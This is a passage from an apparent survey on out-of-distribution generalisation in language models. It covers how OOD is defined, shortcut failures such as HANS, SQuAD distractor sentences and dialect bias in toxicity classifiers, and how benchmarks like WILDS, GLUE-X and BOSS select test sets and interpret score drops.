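Hard examples from the training distribution cause the opposite problem. Suppose that 10% of reviews are sarcastic in both the training and test data, and that a model scores 60% on those and 95% on the rest. Under the performance-based definition, the sarcastic reviews would count as OOD even though the distribution has not shifted. Collecting more sarcastic reviews or using a larger model might help, but a method for handling distribution shift would target a shift that does not exist.

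Benchmark builders consider model performance when choosing test sets because nearly any two datasets differ, and they want the differences that matter. A test on which no model loses accuracy is also of little use for comparing methods. But selecting test sets on which models lose accuracy inflates the average OOD gap. If a model loses 10 points on five of ten candidate test sets and nothing on the other five, its average loss is 5 points. On a benchmark made only of the first five, its average loss would be 10 points.

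Adversarial tests explicitly search for edits to a text that make the model fail, so accuracy on the successful edits doesn't measure how often the model fails on edited text in general. Li and colleagues describe how researchers in this area instead report the attack success rate and the number of model queries the attack needed.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) contains a milder form of the same idea. It defines OOD data by a difference in distribution, but then concludes that a model trained with ERM "will perform poorly" on such data. That doesn't follow, since the meaning-based rule is a counterexample and ERM would select it if the shortcut were weaker. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes only the weaker claim that ERM "may fail severely". It is safer to define the shift by a property of the data,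 such as its date, source or language, before running any model. The OOD gap is then a finding, and it can be zero or negative.

### New classes

In research on OOD detection, which tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs, the term often means, more narrowly, that an input belongs to none of the classes in the training data. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown a fox. A similar case in language is a program that sorts customer messages into "billing" and "delivery" and receives a job application. However well the program generalises, it can't choose the right label, because neither one fits. It should reject the message or pass it to a person. A system can be good at recognising such messages and bad at classifying billing questions in unfamiliar wording, or the reverse, so Tamang and colleagues argue that models need both abilities.

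They count new classes as concept shift, but this stretches the term, because the right labels for cats and dogs have not changed. In the terms used here, the fox example is closer to an extreme label shift, in which the share of one class rises from zero.

A model that writes free text does not choose from a fixed list of classes, so *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, rejects the class-based definition of OOD. It defines OOD cases by what training tends to neglect, such as objects that are not the main subject of a picture. This is a reasonable guess about the training data, but it remains an assumed shift in Hupkes and colleagues' sense unless someone checks it against those data.

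### One input and several training distributions

All the definitions so far compare the test data with one training distribution. As the Finnish example in the first section showed, a language model has several, and an input can be familiar from pretraining but new to fine-tuning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, build this into the definition. An input x is OOD with respect to training stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution "in some specified sense", for example if

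p_k(x) < τ_k,

where p_k(x) is the probability of the input at stage k and τ_k is a threshold chosen for that stage. The input is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for some stage that matters to the task.

Specifying which training stage an input is OOD for helps diagnose errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which may be ID for pretraining and OOD for SFT. If the model gets it wrong, it has probably failed to follow the instruction, even though it can write the code. A few fine-tuning examples in that format might solve the problem. They would not help with a plainly worded question about a programming library that no training stage covered, because the model has not learned about the library.

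The definition leaves several decisions open, including how to measure "unlikely". If each token in a request has a probability of about 1/10 given the tokens before it, a 20-token request has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ and a 200-token request about 10⁻²⁰⁰. A single threshold on raw probability would therefore mark long requests as OOD simply for being long, so researchers need to correct for length.

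Another gap is that the definition considers only inputs. "Who is the prime minister?" is as ordinary a question after an election as before it, so it stays ID for every stage even though the right answer has changed, which is a concept shift. Wang and colleagues do count facts newer than the pretraining data as OOD, and use them to argue for systems that can look things up, but their formal definition doesn't cover such cases.

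Researchers also have to decide which stages "matter to the task" before they see the result, or the definition becomes circular again. Suppose a model fine-tuned only in English answers Finnish questions well. A researcher might conclude that fine-tuning wasn't a relevant stage for language and that the questions were therefore ID. If the model had answered badly, the same researcher might have called them OOD.

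Even a precise definition is hard to apply if the data are secret. Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable if there is no sample. Olmo 3's distributions are fully observable because its data are published, but those of proprietary models often are not, particularly for pretraining. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting OOD inputs, lists undisclosed training data among the obstacles to using such methods on large language models. It adds that the ID data are so broad that OOD examples are hard to find, and that training in several phases makes the meaning of "in-distribution" ambiguous.

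*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) considers it "very difficult, if not impossible" to define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for a large language model in general, but feasible for a particular application. For a banking assistant, requests for poems would be OOD because they have nothing to do with its purpose. This definition is usable, but it changes the meaning of "OOD" from unfamiliar to unwanted, since the model may have seen thousands of poems in pretraining and may write one without trouble.

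*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the older approach and recommends measuring the OOD gap and accuracy on designated OOD datasets, such as the reading test NewsQA. Both measures suit a classifier fine-tuned on one known dataset. When a user prompts a language model without fine-tuning it, there is no agreed ID dataset for calculating the gap, and a public test like NewsQA is OOD only if the model's training data contain nothing similar.

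Researchers can also avoid the problem by controlling all of the training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen percentage of words, which let them set the size of the shift. Each typo kept the word's length, and the model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't also change how the text split into tokens. "OOD" has a clear meaning here, although it depends on the expectation that GPT-4 spells correctly. The drawback is that the model is far simpler than those people use. The same paper also treats jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety training, as a form of OOD input. That classification is much less certain for a model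 with a large pretraining corpus, since the web contains many discussions of jailbreaks.

### Is the scoring rule part of the distribution?

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, extends the idea of a distribution beyond the text. It describes a language model benchmark as a combination of three parts:

Q_eval = Q_prompt × Q_format × Q_score.

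A benchmark can differ from actual use in any of three distributions: the questions, the formats in which they appear, and the scoring rules or judges. On this view, "the scoring rule is part of the distribution", and a model that does well under one judge may not do well under another.

Zhao calls the formula schematic, and the claim is not literally true for ordinary testing. In the definition of risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the loss ℓ is the scoring rule and the distribution governs only x and y, so changing ℓ changes the score without changing the data. The warning is still useful because comparisons between ID and OOD tests often change both the scoring rule and the data. Suppose a model scores 90% on an ID test where another language model judges the answers, and 75% on an OOD test that requires an exact match with a reference answer. Some of the 15-point difference may come from the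 stricter rule, which counts "Paris, France" as wrong when the reference is "Paris". If the model would also score 75% on the ID test with exact matching, there is no OOD gap under that rule.

The claim does become literally true when the scores are used for training. In preference tuning and RL, a judge's verdict serves as the label. If a model learns from one judge and is then scored by another that prefers shorter answers, the same response to the same request can go from good to bad. This is a concept shift, because the right answer to the same prompt has changed.

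## Which failures have been documented in language tasks?

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly found that language models with high scores on held-out data failed on simple variations of the same task. The models were small by current standards, and each was trained or fine-tuned for a single task. The experiments are still instructive because the researchers had the training data and could build tests around particular shortcuts in it.

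### Answers that one sentence gives away

Many of these experiments used natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." Then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

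This example comes from the instructions for SNLI, a dataset from 2015. Crowdworkers saw image captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. MNLI, a later dataset, used the same method with premises from several genres. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether a simple classifier could predict the answers from the hypotheses alone, using their words and word pairs. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 34% and 35%, respectively.

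The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. To write an entailment quickly, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose or a reason. For a contradiction, they used negation words or a word like "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a caption. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts. Even the most predictive words were infrequent, so the classifier must have used many small clues. Hypothesis length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

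A hypothesis-only score shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses it. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI. The difference suggests that the model relied on the shortcut, although the hard items may have been harder for other reasons. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have scored close to zero on the hard items, so this one must also have compared the sentences.

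The problem affected more than two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten NLI datasets. Li and colleagues list similar shortcuts in other tasks. Fact-checking models could often judge a claim without seeing the evidence. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 88.6% of the reference summaries came from the first half of the article, so a summariser could do well while ignoring the second half.

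### Sentences made of the same words

The crowdworkers' habits also made it possible for models to use shared words as a sign of entailment, the shortcut that HANS, described in the previous section, is designed to detect. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested models for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model Google released in 2018, on MNLI and then ran it on HANS.

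| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is… | Premise and hypothesis for which this is wrong | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." | 4% |
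| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." | 16% |

HANS has 10,000 pairs for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work. On the pairs where they fail, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. It was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

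In the MNLI training data, 2,158 pairs fitted the lexical overlap rule and only 261 broke it, so training did little to discourage the model from relying on the rule. In 133 of those 261, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit these 133 pairs by adding a second shortcut about negation, without learning anything about word order.

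HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on the HANS sample. The crowdworkers did about equally well on HANS whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcuts probably don't explain their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size. BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed. The network could therefore make the distinction when trained on examples that required it. But some of what it learned was specific to the templates. In one run, the added data included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that did entail the hypothesis,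 although it had classified them all correctly before. On a separate test with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### One hundred runs of the same model

These results came from a single fine-tuned BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much the outcome depended on chance. The runs used the same training examples and pretrained parameters, and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers.

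| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI held-out data | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS lexical overlap, where the shortcut is right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS lexical overlap, where the shortcut is wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – premise with a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
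| – premise with two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The runs performed almost identically on MNLI. The best and worst scores differed by 1.2 points, less than the 1.4-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single score on a test of about this size. Any two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the 9,815 examples on average. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on another 526.

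On the pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut fails, the best and worst runs differed by 50 points. The runs had evidently learned different things about word order. Some of the gap could come from how often each run answered "not entailment", which is the right answer to all these pairs, but that can't explain all of it, because every run still recognised at least 93% of the true entailments with lexical overlap.

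None of the runs mastered the task, however. The highest score, 55%, is barely better than guessing. The experiment therefore separates runs that nearly always followed the shortcut from runs that followed it about half the time.

The 100 runs also include both kinds of failure that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish. All of them failed on the passive pairs, and none scored above 14% where the subsequence shortcut is wrong, as expected when the training data favour the wrong rule. On pairs with swapped subjects and objects, the training data did not determine which rule a run learned, so the result depended on the random seed. When results depend on the seed, comparing two training methods with one run each may only show which one had the luckier seed.

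McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima (parameter settings that no small change improves) that are equally good on MNLI. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connected their parameters. These groups were essentially the same as those based on lexical overlap scores, with runs that followed the shortcut in one low-loss region and runs that generalised better in another.

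### Distracting sentences in a reading test

In SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, a model answers a question by picking out a piece of a Wikipedia paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The best system scored 84.7 in 2017, compared with 91.2 for people. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it.

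A program drafted the sentences. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed the key words "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then chose a false answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

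Each of the 16 published models then answered 1,000 questions, and their average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst case, because the researchers tried up to five added sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the score most. With one sentence chosen at random, the average was 46.6. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a random added sentence. The models had mostly learned to look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question, which works well in a paragraph with only one such phrase.

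This is nearly the opposite of the better-known failure of image classifiers, which can give a different answer after a change too small for people to see. Jia and Liang call their reading models too stable, because the models treated a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution as if it were about ABC's domestic distribution.

### Moving between kinds of review

HANS and the distractor sentences are artificial, so they don't show how much accuracy models lose under ordinary changes in text. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, measured this loss for seven tasks. For sentiment analysis, they used reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines. They fine-tuned models on each kind of review and tested them on all six.

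When classifying the sentiment of reviews, DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with 435 million parameters, averaged an F1 of 96.2 on the kind of review it was fine-tuned on and 94.1 on other kinds. The average loss was 2.1 points, but the worst pair of training and test review types had a loss of 9.6. The average fell much further, from 72.0 to 50.2, when the model had to judge sentiment towards particular aspects of a product or service, such as a laptop's battery.

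Calderon and colleagues argue that such losses are easy to misread. Suppose a model scores 90 on book reviews, its training data, and 75 on airline reviews. The loss of 15 points, which they call the source drop, is the OOD gap. But if a model fine-tuned on airline reviews would itself score only 80 on them, most of the loss arises because airline reviews are harder. Only the remaining 5 points, the target drop, come from training on the wrong kind of text. The two measures differ by exactly the difference in difficulty:

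source drop = target drop + (score on source − score on target, each after training on the same kind of text).

Figures from *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) illustrate the difference. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews of businesses scored 98.2% on Yelp and 88.9% on SST-2, a set of film reviews. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 scored 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp. Judging by the OOD gap, the first model generalises badly and the second perfectly. The target drops are much closer, at 4.9 points for the first and 3.8 for the second. The OOD gaps differ more because SST-2 reviews are harder to classify than Yelp reviews.

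Calderon and colleagues conclude that tests like HANS are useful for diagnosis but make models look worse at handling natural shifts than they are. This is fair for average performance, but accuracy can fall sharply for a particular group even when the average drop is small.

### Dialect and words for identity

An early example involved Perspective, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of comments. Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 that it tended to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" (recounted in Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*). The word "gay" had appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments in its training data, which came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The tool therefore used the word as a shortcut for detecting toxicity, which failed when people used it to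 describe themselves.

Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar effect with dialect. They trained a classifier on each of five sets of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech or abuse, then ran the classifiers on tweets from two groups of users. An earlier statistical model had identified these groups from their vocabulary. One group mostly used language typical of Black neighbourhoods in the United States, and the other mostly used language typical of white ones.

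A classifier trained on one dataset marked 17.3% of the first group's tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second group's. It marked 4.9% and 1.9%, respectively, as hate speech. Classifiers trained on the other four datasets also flagged the first group's tweets more often in nearly every category.

Nobody had labelled the tweets in the two groups for abuse, so these percentages are not error rates. Some of the difference could come from how often each group used particular words. To allow for this, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same sensitive word. In most cases the difference shrank but did not disappear.

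The labels were probably part of the cause. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that annotators' judgements of toxicity correlated strongly with signs of African American English. If annotators wrongly mark harmless tweets in this dialect as offensive, a classifier that copies them will score well on held-out tweets labelled by the same annotators. Unlike with HANS, new text alone would not reveal the error. Someone has to relabel the tweets, preferably a person who knows the dialect. A larger model trained on the same labels would not solve the problem either.

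### What is left of these failures in current models

By 2023, the loss from moving between kinds of review had nearly disappeared for large prompted models. Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-4 four solved examples from one kind of review and asked it to classify another. On a subset of three kinds, its average F1 was 95.2 when the examples came from the same kind of review and 94.7 when they did not. Fine-tuning makes a model depend much more on the kind of text it learned from than a few prompt examples do, and the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7. GPT-4 still scored up to 11.0 points lower on a new kind of review than on the kind its examples came from (the source drop). But it scored at most 2.0 points lower than it did with examples from the new kind (the target drop), so at least 9 of the 11 points came from the new reviews being harder.

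Overlapping words still seem to matter, though less than they did for BERT. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested large language models on NLI pairs that contain metaphors. The models tended to do worse when the two sentences shared less wording and when the sentences were longer. The paper suggests that high overlap may explain the models' good results on some of the metaphorical pairs. This is weaker evidence than HANS provides, because the pairs also differed in other ways. The paper measured overlap by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. That count tends to grow with sentence length, so the effects of overlap and length are hard to separate.

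Large models also have shortcuts that nobody tested for in 2019. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they rely on links between a sentence's grammar and its subject area. For example, if questions with a certain structure were always about geography in the training data, a model might treat any question with that structure as a geography question. The evidence is strongest for models whose fine-tuning data are public. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because nobody outside the companies could confirm that those models had been trained on the data in question. The tests did not include models that write out a chain of thought before answering.

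It is harder to say whether the strongest models of 2026 still make the errors that HANS and the distractor sentences exposed. They probably rarely confuse who called whom. But both tests have been public for years, so training data drawn from the web may include them and their answers. New sentences built on the same principles would be more informative than the original ones.

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can bring shortcuts back. SNLI still contains artefacts that any model trained on it can learn. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a small model of BERT's generation, and reported 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. This result is more informative about the dataset than about current models. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment by Matton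 and colleagues described earlier, in which much larger models learned a shortcut from their fine-tuning data.

The random seed also matters mainly to people who fine-tune. Everyone who prompts a given model uses the same parameters, which come from a single training run. A company that fine-tunes its own copy makes a new run each time, and the held-out score may not show whether the model learned the task or the shortcut. Repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds would reveal some of the variation, but it takes more compute.

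## How are out-of-distribution benchmarks built, and what do their scores measure?

HANS and the distractor sentences each tested for one suspected shortcut. A benchmark has the broader purpose of letting researchers compare many models or training methods on the same shifts. Its builders have to choose how to produce a shift and what to compare the OOD score with, and both choices affect what the score means.

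### Ways to build a shifted test

| Method | Example | What a low score can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out a whole source or group | Test on reviewers who wrote none of the training reviews | The model depends on habits of the sources it learned from | Sources differ in many ways at once |
| Split by a property | Train on short sentences and test on long ones | The model does not extend what it learned along that property | The split may be more extreme than anything in real use |
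| Write challenge items | HANS | The model relies on a particular shortcut | The score doesn't show how often such items occur in practice |
| Perturb existing items | Add typing errors to comments | The edit itself changes the model's answer | The edit may change the right answer too |
| Collect new data | Test on tweets posted after the training tweets | How the model will probably do on the next data of that kind | New labels cost money, and the cause of a drop is hard to identify |

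Perturbation gives the cleanest comparison, because every edited item has an original with the same intended answer. If a model gets "a wonderful film" right and "a wonderfull film" wrong, the misspelling must be responsible. New data come closest to the question most users care about, but they give the least clean comparison, because topic, style and difficulty may all have changed.

Splitting a dataset by a property of its examples requires no new labels. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) uses two such splits. The first puts roughly the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set, so every test sentence is longer than any in training. The second, which the paper calls adversarial, represents sentences as points in space and uses the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen point as the test set. This removes a whole region of the data from training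 and approximates the split with the greatest distance between training and test data, which would take too long to find exactly.

### WILDS and GLUE-X

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as new hospitals or new wildlife cameras. Two of the datasets contain ordinary text and one contains program code. Each shift also had to cause a large drop in performance, and the training data had to come from several sources so that a method had some chance of learning what stays the same across them.

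The text datasets focus on people for whom a model may do worse than its average accuracy suggests. A toxicity classifier for comments from news sites had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst, was only 56.0%. Subgroups were defined by the identities a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. A model that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%, so it did worse than that for about a tenth of reviewers.

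Part of a gap like the one on Amazon can arise by chance. If each reviewer has few test reviews, some will get low scores even when the model works equally well for everyone. Koh and colleagues calculated this effect for a similar test on Yelp, with 25 reviews per reviewer. The average was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%, but chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. Chance could therefore account for about 11 of the 15.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile.

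In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept the training data of eight GLUE tasks and added 15 out-of-distribution test sets, most of them existing public datasets. They fine-tuned 19 models, whose scores on the new sets were on average 20% lower, in relative terms, than their in-distribution scores. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, a drop of 14.6 points or 16%.

Human annotators also took the same OOD tests. They received basic instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each new one. They averaged 81.3, and the best model scored 6.7 points lower. A perfect score is evidently not a realistic target on these tests.

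### BOSS, step by step

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier benchmarks, including GLUE-X, had chosen datasets mainly for their popularity. Some of the resulting shifts were slight, which could make models look more robust than they were. Their benchmark, BOSS, has 20 datasets covering five tasks, with one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test sets per task.

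The benchmark's builders first gathered candidate datasets from public archives and dropped those from before 2010, leaving seven. They then made the labels comparable by sorting them into negative, neutral and positive. For Amazon and Yelp, they kept only reviews with one, three or five stars. IMDb has no neutral class, and neither does DSC, a second set of Amazon reviews.

Next, they chose the training dataset, which had to be large and varied. IMDb and DSC were unsuitable because a model trained on them would never learn to answer "neutral", and SemEval and SST had too few examples. They chose Amazon, which covers 29 product categories, and sampled 10,000 training reviews for each answer.

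To measure similarity, they used SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the vectors in each dataset and compared the averages on a scale where 100 means that two averages point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model from Google, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate dataset.

| Test set | Text | Answers | Similarity to Amazon | Score | OOD gap |
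|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 3 | 100 | 90.94 | – |
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 86.02 | 95.63 | −4.69 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 36.67 | 92.69 | −1.75 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 3 | 49.22 | 89.25 | 1.69 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 33.70 | 75.16 | 15.78 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 24.74 | 49.90 | 41.04 |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be difficult for models | 3 | 57.30 | 47.38 | 43.56 |

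Yuan and colleagues allowed only one dataset from each kind of source and preferred datasets that had low similarity to Amazon and caused a large drop in performance. They selected SST, SemEval and DynaSent. They rejected IMDb because it comes from the same kind of source as SST, is slightly more similar to Amazon and caused no drop.

IMDb and SST were also their main example of a weak shift. Researchers often train on one and test on the other, but the two have a similarity of 84.62, among the highest of any pair. Both contain opinions about films. However, an IMDb review averages about 230 words and an SST item about 19, a considerable shift in length that the similarity score mostly doesn't reflect.

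Similarity to the training data also doesn't predict how well the model does. DynaSent is more similar to the training set, Amazon, than Yelp or IMDb is, yet it causes the largest drop. The same was true of the candidate test sets for reading comprehension, where the model was trained on SQuAD. SQuAD Shifts was the least similar to SQuAD, at 42.83, but the benchmark excludes it because the model still scored 89.02 on it. The benchmark includes AdversarialQA, despite its similarity of 96.29, because people wrote its questions specifically to expose the weaknesses of models trained on SQuAD. In cases like these, the size of the drop mattered more than similarity in choosing test sets.

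The same procedure produced the test sets for the other four tasks. Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

| Task | Training dataset and ID score | OOD test sets and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, 87.15 | AdvCivil, 57.47; Implicit Hate, 63.77; ToxiGen, 68.83 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI, 89.40 | ANLI, 36.19; ContractNLI, 37.06; WANLI, 63.32 |
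| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD, 79.89 | CoNLL, 69.10; E-NER, 48.01; WNUT, 45.45 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, 93.14 | AdversarialQA, 51.19; NewsQA, 63.77; SearchQA, 37.47 |

The 15 OOD sets differ in the type of shift as well as in topic. AdvCivil perturbs Civil Comments with typing errors and distracting sentences, and three people checked that the labels still held. ANLI contains items that people wrote to fool a model. ContractNLI uses whole legal contracts as premises, which average about 1,700 words, compared with 20 in MNLI. An average score over these sets therefore combines measures of several different abilities.

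### What a drop in score can contain

BOSS shows how much the choice of datasets can affect a benchmark's scores. T5-large lost an average of 15.9 points across all six candidate sentiment datasets, but 33.5 across the three selected for the benchmark. Using T5-large to choose the datasets also puts that model at a disadvantage, since other models may have different weaknesses.

WILDS also selected for large drops in performance, but Koh and colleagues published some of the shifts they rejected, including a shift over time. A BERT model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Training on reviews from the later years instead improved accuracy by at most 1.1 points in any year.

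An OOD gap can also reflect a difference in difficulty between the two test sets. T5-large scored higher on DSC than on its own test data, although both consist of Amazon reviews, probably because DSC has no neutral reviews, which are likely the hardest to classify. The target drop from the previous section accounts for difficulty by comparing the model with one trained on the target, so it can reveal a loss that the OOD gap misses. Koh and colleagues trained a model on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews, an OOD gap of only 0.2 points. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing, so the target drop was 7.8 points.

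Datasets can share label names but assign them by different rules. In BOSS, a "neutral" Amazon review is one with three stars, which often means the customer liked some things and disliked others. A neutral tweet may express no opinion. A model that has learned to recognise mixed feelings could mislabel such tweets even if it understands them. T5-large did well on Yelp, where stars also define the labels, and badly on SemEval and DynaSent, where they do not. These results are consistent with the difference in labelling rules but don't prove that it is the cause, because the texts differ too.

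Errors in the labels also lower scores. Suppose a model is truly right on 95% of items in two datasets with two possible answers. If 2% of the labels in the ID set and 12% in the OOD set are wrong at random, it will score 93.2% on the first and 84.2% on the second. The OOD gap is 9 points, although the model is equally good on both. (These numbers are invented.)

Koh and colleagues found a possible case of noisy data in New York police records. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Models performed worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, and models trained specifically on the groups with the worst results did no better. These pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops, so they were not underrepresented in the training data. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records were noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased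 policing.

A target-trained model and a human score help to separate these causes, but in different ways.

| Cause of a low OOD score | Does it also lower the score of a target-trained model? | Does it also lower the score of people who know only the source task? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar kind of text | No | Usually not |
| Harder items | Yes | Often |
| Different labelling rule | No | Yes |
| Random errors in the labels | Yes | Yes |

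The target drop removes the effect of harder items and random label errors, but it still includes any difference in labelling rules, because a target-trained model learns the target's rules. Human scores can help detect such a difference if the people saw only the source's instructions, as in GLUE-X. If they do well where the model fails, the labelling rules are probably not the cause. Neither comparison shows whether the benchmark's builders chose the test sets because they produced large drops.

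For a fair comparison, a model trained on the target needs about as much training data as the original model, but that much target data is often unavailable. WILDS therefore often replaces part of the original training data with target examples and tests on the remaining target examples. This requires fewer new labels and also checks whether a single model can do well on both distributions, which is what a small λ means in the bound from the second section. However, a model trained on both may do worse on the target than one trained only on the target.

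When no model has been trained on the target data, a model with different training can still give a rough indication of how much of a score gap comes from harder items or different labels. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with no examples, and it scored 85.63 on Amazon, 77.04 on SST, 74.46 on DynaSent and 68.33 on SemEval. It beat the fine-tuned T5-large by 27 points on DynaSent, so a model can label most of those sentences correctly. On SST, it was only 2 points better. GPT-3.5 scored 8.6 points lower on SST than on Amazon, which suggests that these causes explain about half of T5-large's 15.8-point gap between the two datasets. This is only an estimate, because GPT-3.5 has its own weaknesses and may have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

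### The dispute over random and standard splits

Researchers also disagree about how to divide a dataset when no one intends a shift. Many datasets have a standard split, a fixed division into training and test data that everyone uses. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) warn in *We need to talk about standard splits* that a field can gradually overfit to one such test set, because papers tend to appear only if they report an improvement on it.

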